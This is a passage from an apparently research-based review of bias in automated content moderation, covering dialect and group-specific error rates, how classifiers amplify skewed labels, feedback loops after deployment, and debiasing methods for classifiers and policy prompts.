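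The choice of dataset can also reverse a conclusion about a group. Among the groups tested, OpenAI's service had its lowest pinned AUC for LGBTQ people on Civil Comments but its highest, 95%, on HateXplain, a dataset of shorter posts. All five services had difficulty with implicit abuse, missing between 22% and 55% of the posts in a dataset of real examples.

Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives to find out what had gone wrong. Depending on the service, 22% to 53% of these were neutral or descriptive statements that named a group, and another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, posts that challenge hate.

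These results are from 2024, and companies can change their services without announcing it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats the same audit at regular intervals. It sends Wikipedia text on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and asks chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text. For example, it detected that GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel in August 2025. The audit covers topics rather than errors about groups, but auditors could repeat a test for group errors in the same way.

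### Language models and political personas

Törnberg found that 18 of 19 language models labelled AAE toxic more often, which shows that newer systems can have the same dialect bias as older ones. They can also acquire a political bias from their instructions. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six openly available models short descriptions of fictional people to imitate. The models answered a political questionnaire in each persona, and for each model the team kept 400 personas whose answers were extreme.

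On general hate speech, the personas barely affected overall accuracy, but they changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. With left-wing libertarian personas, Llama-3.1-70B caught more hateful posts than with right-wing authoritarian ones (83.5% versus 73.8%), but it also wrongly flagged more harmless posts.

The team then tested three of the models on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labelled hateful. The results below are for Llama-3.1-70B. The odds of detection are the share of posts flagged divided by the share missed, and the odds ratio is the left-wing personas' odds divided by the right-wing personas' odds.

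| Target of the hate | Flagged with left-wing personas | Flagged with right-wing personas | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 |

With either kind of persona, the model was better at detecting attacks on the persona's own side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged more posts when given left-wing personas, regardless of the target.

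The experiment shows that changing a prompt can shift errors from one group to another while overall accuracy stays the same, so a platform that edits its policy prompt has reason to rerun its group tests. It does not show that ordinary policy prompts are partisan, because few platforms would tell a moderation model to imitate a political extremist. It also can't show whether the personas led the models to flag harmless political speech, because every political post was hateful.

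### Saying who is harmed, and how

In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues argued that research on "bias" in language technology is often vague about which harms it addresses and who suffers them. They distinguished allocational harm, in which a system gives some people fewer opportunities or resources, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* acknowledges this distinction but classifies studies mainly by the source of the bias and the group affected, which leaves the harm less clear.

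Dixon and colleagues give an example that supports the objection. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to all comments containing "gay". Its AUC is the same however a website uses the scores, but the effect on commenters differs. If the website deletes high-scoring comments, people who want to discuss gay life lose their chance to speak. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner and others later. If the site publishes all comments in one batch after review, the bias may not affect any author.

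A false positive equality difference of 74.13 therefore doesn't show harm by itself. Davidson and colleagues expected enforcement based on these datasets to penalise Black users, but they didn't test a working platform. A platform can estimate the harm because it knows its own threshold and what happens to flagged posts. If it removes 10% of harmless posts in AAE and 5% of other harmless posts, it wrongly removes 50,000 more posts per million harmless AAE posts than it would at the lower rate.

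Which posts to test also depends on the harm being measured. A test on posts that mention Muslims can show how well a system protects them from abuse, but testers must know which posts Muslims wrote to find out whether the system also silences them.

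## How models amplify bias in their training data

A gap in error rates shows that a classifier treats two groups differently, but not where the difference came from. Suppose annotators labelled 60% of the posts containing a certain identity term as abusive. A classifier that flags 60% of such posts has inherited this skew, along with any mistakes the annotators made. If it flags 80%, it has amplified the skew, because it links the term to abuse more strongly than the training data does. If the platform uses the classifier's decisions to choose or label new training posts, a feedback loop can make the skew grow after release.

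Relabelling the posts can remove an inherited skew. Amplification and feedback loops can arise even when every label is correct.

### From 60% to 100%

Suppose 1,000 training posts contain an identity term, 600 are labelled abusive and 400 harmless, and nothing else in the posts distinguishes the two groups. That proportion is plausible, since more than half of the comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data that Dixon and colleagues used were probably toxic.

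The classifier has to treat all 1,000 posts alike. It will be right 600 times if it flags them all and 400 times if it flags none, so the most accurate classifier flags them all. Although only 60% of the posts are labeled harmful, it flags 100%, including 400 harmless ones. Flagging a random 60% would keep the original proportion, but only 52% of the decisions would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

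Amplification can happen even when the scores are not skewed. If a classifier gave every post a score of 0.6, the scores would exactly match the share of posts labelled abusive, and a moderator who saw them could tell that four in ten such posts are harmless. Amplification begins when the platform applies a threshold. Because every post has the same score, any threshold flags either all the posts or none of them, never 60%. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 1,000 posts, while a threshold of 0.7 flags none and leaves up 600 abusive ones.

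### Measuring amplification

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of software that marks school science answers, use a simple measure for two groups. Applied to moderation, it compares two gaps:

gap in labels = share of the group's posts labelled abusive − share of other posts labelled abusive

gap in decisions = share of the group's posts flagged − share of other posts flagged

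amplification = gap in decisions − gap in labels

Suppose the training data also contains 9,000 posts without the identity term, of which 10% are abusive, again with nothing to distinguish the abusive posts from the rest. The most accurate classifier flags none of the 9,000. The gap between the two groups is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points in labels and 100 − 0 = 100 points in decisions, so amplification is 50 points.

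Wang and colleagues show that amplification also equals the sum of two differences in errors between the groups. In the example, false positives make up 40% of the posts with the term and none of the others, while false negatives make up 10% of the other posts and none of those with the term. These differences of 40 and 10 points add up to the same 50 points. The percentages are shares of all posts in each group, whereas a false positive rate is a share of only the harmless posts.

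In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had earlier proposed a measure that works for any number of groups and labels. It averages the changes in each group's share, counting a change as positive if it strengthens an association already in the data. In this example, the changes of 40 and 10 points average 25 points. Another measure, from *DPA* (2024), uses a second model that is given only the group. It compares how well that model guesses the true labels with how well it guesses the classifier's predictions.

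Amplification and a gap in error rates can occur separately. In Borkan and colleagues' data, the share of comments labelled toxic was 20 percentage points higher among those mentioning gay or lesbian people than overall. A classifier with 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both sets would have no gap in error rates, but it would reduce that difference to 14 points. For COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification between two racial groups at nearly any threshold, but a large gap in false positive rates at every realistic one.

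The measure also compares a model's predictions with the labels, even when the labels are wrong. If annotators mistake harmless African American English (AAE) for abuse and the classifier reproduces their labels perfectly, amplification is zero but the classifier is still unfair. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend the measure only where the labels are known to be true and matching them is desirable. They also advise training a model several times, because versions that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate but amplify bias by different amounts.

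### The first measurements

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show amplification in models that predict several related things at once, in this case who is in a photograph and what they are doing. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% in the model's predictions for new photographs. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points across 66 types of object in a second collection. Associations that were already strong tended to grow most, with an average of 7.2 points for activities where at least 70% of the people shown were of one gender. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

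Wang and Russakovsky later reanalysed the predictions for the second collection and found that part of the amplification came from the model's guesses about gender. Men made up 70% of the people in photographs that showed keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. In photographs of men, however, the model detected fewer keyboards than there were, so the extra association came from guessing "man" too often. Across the whole test set, it predicted "man" for 75.6% of photographs, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the threshold for gender until these two figures matched cut average amplification from 4.0 points to 0.1. A more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 2.1.

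Moderation classifiers don't normally predict gender, so they wouldn't make this particular error. The effect of the threshold is more relevant to them. When scores vary, a badly placed threshold can cause amplification that a better one would remove. In the example where every post scored 0.6, no threshold could have removed it.

### Why training can strengthen a skew

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that some amplification is unavoidable for the most accurate classifier. They measured amplification as how much more often a classifier predicts a label than the label occurs. Their proof assumes that each class's features are normally distributed and independent within the class. The amount of amplification then depends on how common the label is and how far apart the classes are.

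The table shows the results of applying their formula to the 1,000 posts with the identity term. The distance is the gap between the average abusive post and the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations. At a distance of zero, the two kinds of post can't be told apart.

| Distance | Posts flagged | Harmless posts wrongly flagged, out of 400 | Abusive posts missed, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
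| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 798 | 285 | 87 |
| 1 | 675 | 185 | 110 |
| 2 | 616 | 85 | 69 |
| 4 | 601 | 12 | 11 |

Amplification shrinks quickly as the classifier gets other clues. At a distance of 2 it is nearly gone, although the classifier still wrongly flags 85 of the 400 harmless posts. Real posts aren't normally distributed, but Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern in four tabular datasets, including ones on banknotes and diabetes. Amplification there ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points.

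"Unavoidable" here means that any reduction would lower accuracy. A platform that considers a wrongful removal worse than a missed insult has no reason to maximise accuracy and can choose a different balance of errors.

Leino and colleagues also identified an avoidable kind of amplification, which can occur even when the two labels are equally common. With too little training data, a standard training method gives too much weight to weakly informative clues. If most of these clues point to the same label, the classifier predicts that label too often. In their simulations, the effect shrank as the training data grew. In moderation, ordinary words that are slightly more common in abusive posts could have this effect, although these experiments do not show that they do.

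#### Model size, data and confidence

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested possible causes of bias amplification in controlled experiments on images (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, 2022). They divided pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into two classes, then turned some into negatives to create two artificial groups. They set the strength of the link between group and class by choosing how many pictures in each class to turn into negatives.

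No amplification occurred when there was no link, or, on the simplest images, when the link was already perfect. In between, it generally grew with the strength of the link until the link was close to perfect. Other factors mattered too:

- Model size had a V-shaped effect. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models amplified bias because they relied on the easiest clue, which was whether the image was a negative, while large ones could use that clue on top of the others to become more confident.
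- Amplification was greatest with a moderate amount of training data and lower with very little or a lot. A model with very little data may fail to learn the link in the first place.
- Among larger models, amplification rose with overconfidence, as when fewer than 90% of the decisions a model makes with 90% confidence are right. Among smaller models it fell as overconfidence rose, so the overall relationship was weak.
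- Amplification was strongest early in training and mostly declined as accuracy improved. But the setting that gave the highest accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification.

In the experiment most relevant to moderation, each image blended two pictures, one that determined its class and one that determined its group. The model amplified the link between group and class only when the group's picture was easier to see. In text, identity terms and dialect features are easy to detect, while sarcasm is hard. If the same pattern holds for language, amplification should be worst for implicit abuse.

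#### When the majority dominates training

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give a mathematical account of why models learn about small groups late. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is across all its examples. The total loss is the sum of a majority part and a minority part:

L = L₁ + L₀

If 3% of the examples come from the minority and the average error is the same for both groups, the minority's contribution to the error, L₀, is only 3% of the total, L. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that reduces L fastest, and that direction depends mostly on the majority's contribution, L₁.

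Bachoc and colleagues prove that, when the imbalance is strong enough and the loss is suitably smooth, every solution for the full data lies close to a "stereotypical" one that fits the majority alone. Training may reach the stereotypical solution first and then slow down, because the minority's examples only weakly push the model towards the better one. In an image experiment with a minority of about 3%, moving from the stereotypical solution to the better one took an average of 469 further passes through the data, although the model's internal values changed by only about 0.6%. A developer who stopped training when overall accuracy levelled off could therefore release the stereotypical version.

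These experiments used images and tabular data, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier that gives equal weight to every example. In moderation, the minority could be harmless posts that contain an identity term. *BRIDGE the Gap* describes a case with text, in which high-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of the exam data. Wang and colleagues found that scoring models tended to mark those answers too low.

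### Evidence from abuse detection

Few studies have directly tested for bias amplification in abusive language detection. The closest is *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020), which used the two Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had examined. In the test data, annotators had labelled 97% of the African American English (AAE) tweets toxic in the smaller dataset and 71% in the larger one. Classifiers trained on these datasets also flagged some of the remaining AAE tweets, and Xia and colleagues interpret these false positives as amplification.

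That interpretation is plausible, but the share of tweets flagged also depends on how much abuse the classifier misses. In the larger dataset, the standard classifier wrongly labeled about 21% of harmless AAE tweets abusive and 3% hateful. Since harmless tweets were 29% of the AAE total, these errors added about 7 percentage points to the share flagged. Missed abuse would have lowered that share, but Xia and colleagues do not report by how much, or how the share changed for other tweets. In the smaller dataset, only 49 AAE tweets counted as harmless, so the share flagged could rise by at most 3 points, and almost all of the skew came from the labels. Sabadin and colleagues describe models trained on these datasets as propagating the bias in the labels, which fits the evidence better than amplification does.

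Other studies measure related biases, but not whether training amplifies them. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 Americans to rate eight social groups and label posts about them. For each extra point that participants gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. In a separate study, a classifier's errors also followed stereotypes found in language. This is good evidence that classifiers learn social stereotypes, but not that training strengthens them. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) measures "overamplification bias" in toxicity data before any model has trained on it, so its figures describe a possible cause of amplification, not how much occurs.

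Developers could test for bias amplification directly without much difficulty. Using held-out posts, they could compare the share of each group's posts that annotators labelled abusive with the share that the system flags at its real threshold, and repeat the comparison over several training runs.

### Feedback loops after release

Human reviewers can check only a tiny share of a platform's posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Software therefore selects the posts they see. A common method uses two thresholds. The system removes posts above the higher one, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends those in between to reviewers, whose labels help train the next version. Nobody learns the correct labels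 of the posts that the system doesn't send. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the same limitation in systems that use language models.

The effect on later training depends on how the platform turns decisions into labels. In the example, the classifier flagged all 1,000 posts with the identity term and none of the 9,000 others. The table compares the next training sets that would result from reviewing only flagged posts and from reviewing a random sample.

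| Source of the new labels | Posts with the term labelled abusive | Other posts labelled abusive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own decisions | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Reviewers who wrongly uphold half the false positives; other posts count as harmless | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| Reviewers who make no mistakes; other posts count as harmless | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Accurate review of a random sample | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

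Accurate reviewers correct all 400 false positives, so a loop can correct some errors while reinforcing others. But the 900 abusive posts that the classifier missed were not reviewed, so they are labelled harmless in the new data. The gap grows from 50 to 60 points even though no reviewer made a mistake. Leaving unreviewed posts out of the data would not help, because then every labelled example of abuse would contain the identity term.

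User reports could reveal what the classifier misses, but they may contribute little. According to a figure cited in *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, classifiers identified about 95% of all detected hate speech before users reported it. This figure does not show how much hate speech went undetected.

Users' behaviour can also reinforce the feedback loop. Wang and colleagues suggest that low marks could discourage students who are learning English, leaving even fewer good answers by such students to train on. Wrongly removing people's posts could discourage them in a similar way. If the people who wrote half of the 400 harmless posts stopped using the identity term, 75% of the remaining posts with the term would be abusive. This effect is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it, and it would be hard to separate from other reasons why people change how they write.

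#### Training on labels made by models

Training models on the outputs of earlier models does not always increase bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied this process in image classification, image description and text generation, and found that bias remained more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. For example, if 60% of the posts in a group are labelled abusive and a model cannot tell the posts apart, labelling a random 60% as abusive would pass on the same proportion each time. The most accurate classifier would label every post abusive, and so pass on 100% after one round. Random labelling therefore limits drift better but is worse at deciding about individual posts, so a platform might want to use different outputs for training and for enforcement.

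*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text developed wider demographic gaps even as they became better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when models trained on their own output. The experiments used professional biographies, not abusive posts, but they suggest that the usual quality checks could miss a growing bias.

Companies have used model-generated labels in content moderation for several years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using GPT-4, with human review, to help label training data for moderation classifiers. It warns that such classifiers could worsen bias in moderation.

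A labelling model can also add a skew that human labels barely contain. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with at least four. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study had the same tendency. This bias could lead a model to flag supportive comments, such as a reply to the woman's post about the bus that says "You did nothing wrong, and you should report him if you see him again".

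Haiku's bias against "you" also produced a false trend. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, when according to the human labels it fell by 0.12 points. High agreement with the human raters did not guarantee a correct trend. One version of Haiku got the direction wrong even though it agreed with the raters more closely than Google's Gemma, which got it right. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would probably inherit the bias.

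#### Breaking the loop

Yue and Vance have people label a sample chosen at random with known probabilities, then use those labels to correct the model's. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. Lykouris and Weng propose sending some posts to reviewers even when the current decision seems clear, because the labels would help with later decisions. To save reviewers' time, their method allows only one such post in the queue at a time. It performed better than simpler rules in theory and in simulations, but Lykouris and Weng assumed that reviewers always find the true label.

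Feedback loops can form without retraining if a system reuses its own past decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides about a new post by retrieving similar past cases and taking a vote of their labels. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases, and new ones from the system's own logs are kept in a separate store while people audit a sample. This should stop many errors from becoming precedents, provided the auditors check agreement separately for posts by and about different groups. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that follows written policies, and proposes training later versions on moderators' corrections and users' appeals. Appeals can reveal harmless posts that the system removed, but they provide little information about posts whose authors never complained, or about abuse that the system left up.

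## Reducing bias in data, training and instructions

If a classifier wrongly flags too many of one group's posts, its developer can change the training data, the training method or, for a language model, the written instructions. Each of these changes has lowered false positives in some tests. Far fewer tests have measured how much abuse the system missed afterwards, although that abuse may target the same group.

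### Adding harmless examples

If most training posts that contain a word are abusive, the developer can add harmless posts that contain it. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 600 of the 1,000 posts with an identity term were abusive, compared with 15% of the whole set. To lower the abusive share of posts with the term to 15%, the set would need 600 ÷ 0.15 = 4,000 such posts in total, so the developer would have to add 3,000 harmless ones.

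Dixon and colleagues balanced their Wikipedia comments in this way. They took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they could assume was harmless without paying anyone to label it. In a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5% were harmless. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the team balanced each term separately at each length. In all, they added 4,620 examples to 127,820 comments. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random examples instead.

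The false positive equality difference adds up how far each term's false positive rate is from the overall rate. It fell from 74.13 to 52.94, but rose to 77.72 with the random examples, so the improvement came from the identity terms and not from the extra text. The same total for false negatives fell from 36.73 to 30.73, and the classifier still ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 96% of the time. This is a good result for free data, but more than two thirds of the original unevenness remained.

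Balancing can also overcorrect. In the invented example, nothing else distinguished the abusive posts containing the term from the harmless ones, so the most accurate classifier for the balanced data would flag none of them. It would eliminate 400 false positives but start missing 600 abusive posts. Counter-examples help only if the classifier can learn a better clue than the term.

A developer can also create examples by copying training posts and swapping the identity terms. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports how classifiers trained on such copies scored short test phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the name of a group. Training on the copies made scores more consistent across groups for harmless phrases but less consistent for toxic ones.

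### Filtering and relabelling

Training data is harder to balance for African American English (AAE) than for a list of identity terms, partly because annotators may have mislabelled the harmless examples that the developer needs. In 2021, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared several automated remedies on the Founta tweets, one of the two datasets in which Sap and colleagues had found a link between AAE and toxic labels. They looked at bias against AAE and bias linked to particular words, such as swearwords, slurs and the names of groups.

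One remedy was to train the main classifier alongside a small model that predicted the label from the suspect cue alone, such as the presence of a swearword. This encouraged the main classifier to learn patterns other than the cue, and the developers then discarded the small model. The other remedies filtered the data. The team kept only a third of the tweets, chosen by how easily a model could learn them, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from some examples.

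These methods had limited success, and the resulting classifiers still associated both swearing and AAE with toxicity. One likely reason is that all of them leave the labels unchanged. If annotators have marked harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a classifier that ignores the most obvious cue will learn subtler ones that predict the same wrong labels.

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a general language model, rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. A classifier labelled each translation, and they gave the original tweet the same label, since tweets with the same meaning should be equally toxic. This weakened the link between AAE and toxicity, and the team concluded that relabelling biased data works better than correcting for the bias during training. They presented the method as a proof of concept. A poor translation can change what a tweet means,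 and the accuracy of the new labels depends on the classifier.

Asking AAE speakers to relabel the tweets would avoid both problems. Xia and colleagues call relabelling time-consuming and expensive, but only part of a dataset needs it. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) counted 1,265 AAE tweets in the Founta data. Most companies could afford five judgements on each, or about 6,300 in total. Finding suitable annotators may be harder than paying them, and the dialect software will miss some AAE tweets.

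### Constraints and adversaries

A developer who has to keep the existing labels can change what the classifier learns from them. A fairness constraint penalises the classifier during training for treating groups differently. In *ID-XCB* (2024), a study of cyberbullying detection, the groups are posts that contain particular swearwords:

penalty = β × (sum of false positive rate gaps + sum of false negative rate gaps)

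A larger β enforces equality more strictly, which can make the classifier fairer but less accurate. Gencoglu (2020), in *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints*, reports reducing several kinds of bias without harming overall quality, so this loss of accuracy is not inevitable.

A penalty can also produce a good fairness score while making the classifier miss far more toxic content. Halevy and colleagues tested MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores of AAE and other tweets. On the Founta data, the average false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 8.2%, but the share of toxic AAE tweets missed rose from 0.1% to 52.6%, with enormous variation between training runs. The most likely explanation is that in about half of the runs the classifier flagged almost nothing, and so treated all groups nearly equally.

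Adversarial training tries to remove dialect from the information that the classifier uses. Xia and colleagues built a model with three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a set of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the team alternated two steps for ten rounds:

1. Train the adversary to guess the dialect as well as it can.
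2. Train the encoder and classifier to predict toxicity while pushing the adversary's guesses towards 50:50.

The second step minimises the following quantity, with α set at 0.05:

α × error in predicting toxicity + (1 − α) × distance of the adversary's guesses from 50:50

On the Founta data, the share of harmless AAE tweets labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On a separate set of AAE tweets, which the team assumed were all harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Xia and colleagues did not report how much abuse the new classifier missed.

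The method never fully removed dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about 10 points, and toxicity detection worsened sharply after six passes through the Davidson training data or eight through the Founta data. This is understandable because annotators had labelled most AAE tweets toxic, so dialect helps to predict the labels. On the Davidson data, where nearly all AAE tweets were labelled toxic, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but the test included only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the difference is about two tweets.

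Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, repeated the method with a stronger language model. At first, the method made the dialect much harder for the adversary to guess but did not narrow the gap between dialects. The rate of wrong "abusive" labels fell from 8.9% to 8.7% for AAE and from 4.5% to 3.8% for White-aligned English. The researchers then removed White-aligned tweets from the training data until both dialects had the same mix of labels, which by itself lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.7%.

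After this change, adversarial training reduced wrong "abusive" labels for AAE from 10.7% to 8.6%. But wrong "hateful" labels, a more serious accusation, rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE and from 2.3% to 5.8% for White-aligned English. The gap narrowed partly because the classifier mislabeled other people's posts more often. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a similar problem with another group of remedies and calls it bias shift.

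### A second classifier for African American English

Halevy and colleagues kept the original classifier unchanged and added a second one that specialises in AAE. When the first classifier flags a tweet, dialect software estimates whether the tweet is in AAE. If it probably is, the second classifier makes the final decision. The team trained the second classifier on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, so that it could learn the dialect, and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled data.

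The specialist receives only flagged tweets, so it can remove flags but not add them. For AAE, false positives can therefore only fall and missed abuse can only rise. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training. The two teams used different cut-offs for classifying tweets as AAE, so the before-and-after changes are more comparable than the absolute levels.

| Remedy and data | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed | Accuracy on all tweets |
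|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Founta | 20.9% → 17.7% | Not reported | 81.2% → 80.3% |
| Adversarial training, Davidson | 38.3% → 42.6% | Not reported | 91.9% → 90.7% |
| Specialist, Founta | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% | 94.3% → 94.3% |
| Specialist, Davidson | 30.8% → 26.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 96.5% → 96.4% |
| Specialist, four datasets combined (toxic) | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% | 91.5% → 91.4% |
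| Specialist, three datasets combined (hate only) | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% | 94.3% → 94.2% |

The specialist's results look better than the adversary's, but they rest on very few tweets. The Founta test set had about 17 harmless AAE tweets and the Davidson test set about 13, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet on average. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to errors on AAE tweets. In the last row, it fell by 0.1 points while the share of hateful AAE tweets missed rose by 27 points.

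Halevy and colleagues argue that some of the extra misses are corrections of biased labels. They read all 17 AAE tweets that the system got wrong in one run. Annotators had labeled ten of these toxic, but the system had labeled them harmless. The team agreed with the system on five of the ten and could not decide on two. The other three were toxic tweets that the dialect software had mistaken for AAE. Two of these attacked Black people, so a system meant to reduce over-flagging of Black authors let through abuse against Black people.

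### From labelled posts to policy prompts

A platform that uses a policy prompt does not need labelled posts to teach the language model what counts as abuse, which removes one way for annotators' misunderstandings to enter the system. But the prompt does not erase the associations the model learned in earlier training, and the platform still needs reliable labels to check whether the model applies the rules correctly.

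The wording of the rules becomes a new source of error. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that a large set of labelled examples reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while a prompt has to convey the whole policy in one text. The team, from Spotify, tested GPT-4o mini on 2,115 real playlist requests labelled by moderators. They rewrote the policy in several styles without meaning to change its content. Clearly structured rules gave the highest accuracy and wordy ones the lowest.

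Two versions of a prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some of the same requests. Two systems that are each right 79% of the time could disagree on up to 42% of posts if they never made a mistake on the same post. The experiment did not compare error rates between groups. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings, checking fairness between groups, and recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

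Writing rules into a prompt also leaves the model to interpret them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, consider online communities whose volunteers write and enforce their own rules. A community's prompt is one layer in a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority and may override a rule that looks firm. Volunteers who stop applying the rules may lose the local knowledge they need to recognise when a word is a joke or when a rule needs to change. They might also rewrite the rules to suit the model.

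Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't give a community meaningful control over moderation, but they did not study a community that had adopted such a system. Their worry about local knowledge is still relevant to bias, since many of the labelling errors in AAE tweets occurred because outsiders didn't know what words meant within the group.

### Whether better instructions close the gap

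One way to try to correct a model that overlooks attacks on one group is to name that group in the rules. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this on four language models in September 2026. They filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of functional tests, with the names of seven groups in turn. They then compared how often a model missed hate against one group with how often it missed the same sentences about the other six.

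All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

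Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A platform should therefore check its prompt for omitted groups and not assume that naming a group is enough to protect it.

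The woman's post about the bus would need a different instruction, since she is reporting abuse. One of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 test sentences that quoted or referred to hate speech in order to challenge it. It flagged some of these sentences even though its explanations mentioned the quotation. A rule that exempts reported abuse might help, but Wang and Song did not test one.

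Telling the model whose view to take mostly reduces either false positives or missed hate while increasing the other. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge about 200 machine-written statements on each of six groups. The model used no persona, a one-line persona from the targeted group, or a detailed persona built from background material on Wikipedia. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the share of hate missed.

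| Group targeted | No persona | One-line persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 8.3%, 33.3% | 5.5%, 42.2% | 12.0%, 26.7% |
| Jewish people | 17.4%, 49.5% | 8.6%, 60.2% | 16.1%, 51.6% |
| LGBTQ people | 2.8%, 59.6% | 1.9%, 64.9% | 6.7%, 37.2% |
| Mexican people | 3.1%, 62.1% | 3.1%, 69.9% | 4.3%, 46.9% |
| Muslims | 5.1%, 47.8% | 5.1%, 58.6% | 6.1%, 59.5% |
| Women | 3.5%, 45.7% | 1.8%, 59.8% | 5.3%, 31.5% |

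With the one-line persona, the model missed more hate against every group. The detailed persona reduced misses for four groups but increased false positives for all four, and it made both errors more common for Muslims. Neither persona made protection much more even. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of missed hate was 29 percentage points without a persona, 28 with the one-line persona and 33 with the detailed one.

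A single badly chosen prompt does not seem to explain why language models protect some groups less well than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results for eight models, pooled over many prompt variations. Every model was worst at recognising hate against either women or Black people, and best at recognising hate against either LGBTQ people or Christians. Gajewska and colleagues found a different order, with LGBTQ people among the least protected, so a platform can't assume that a published ranking applies to its own model and posts.

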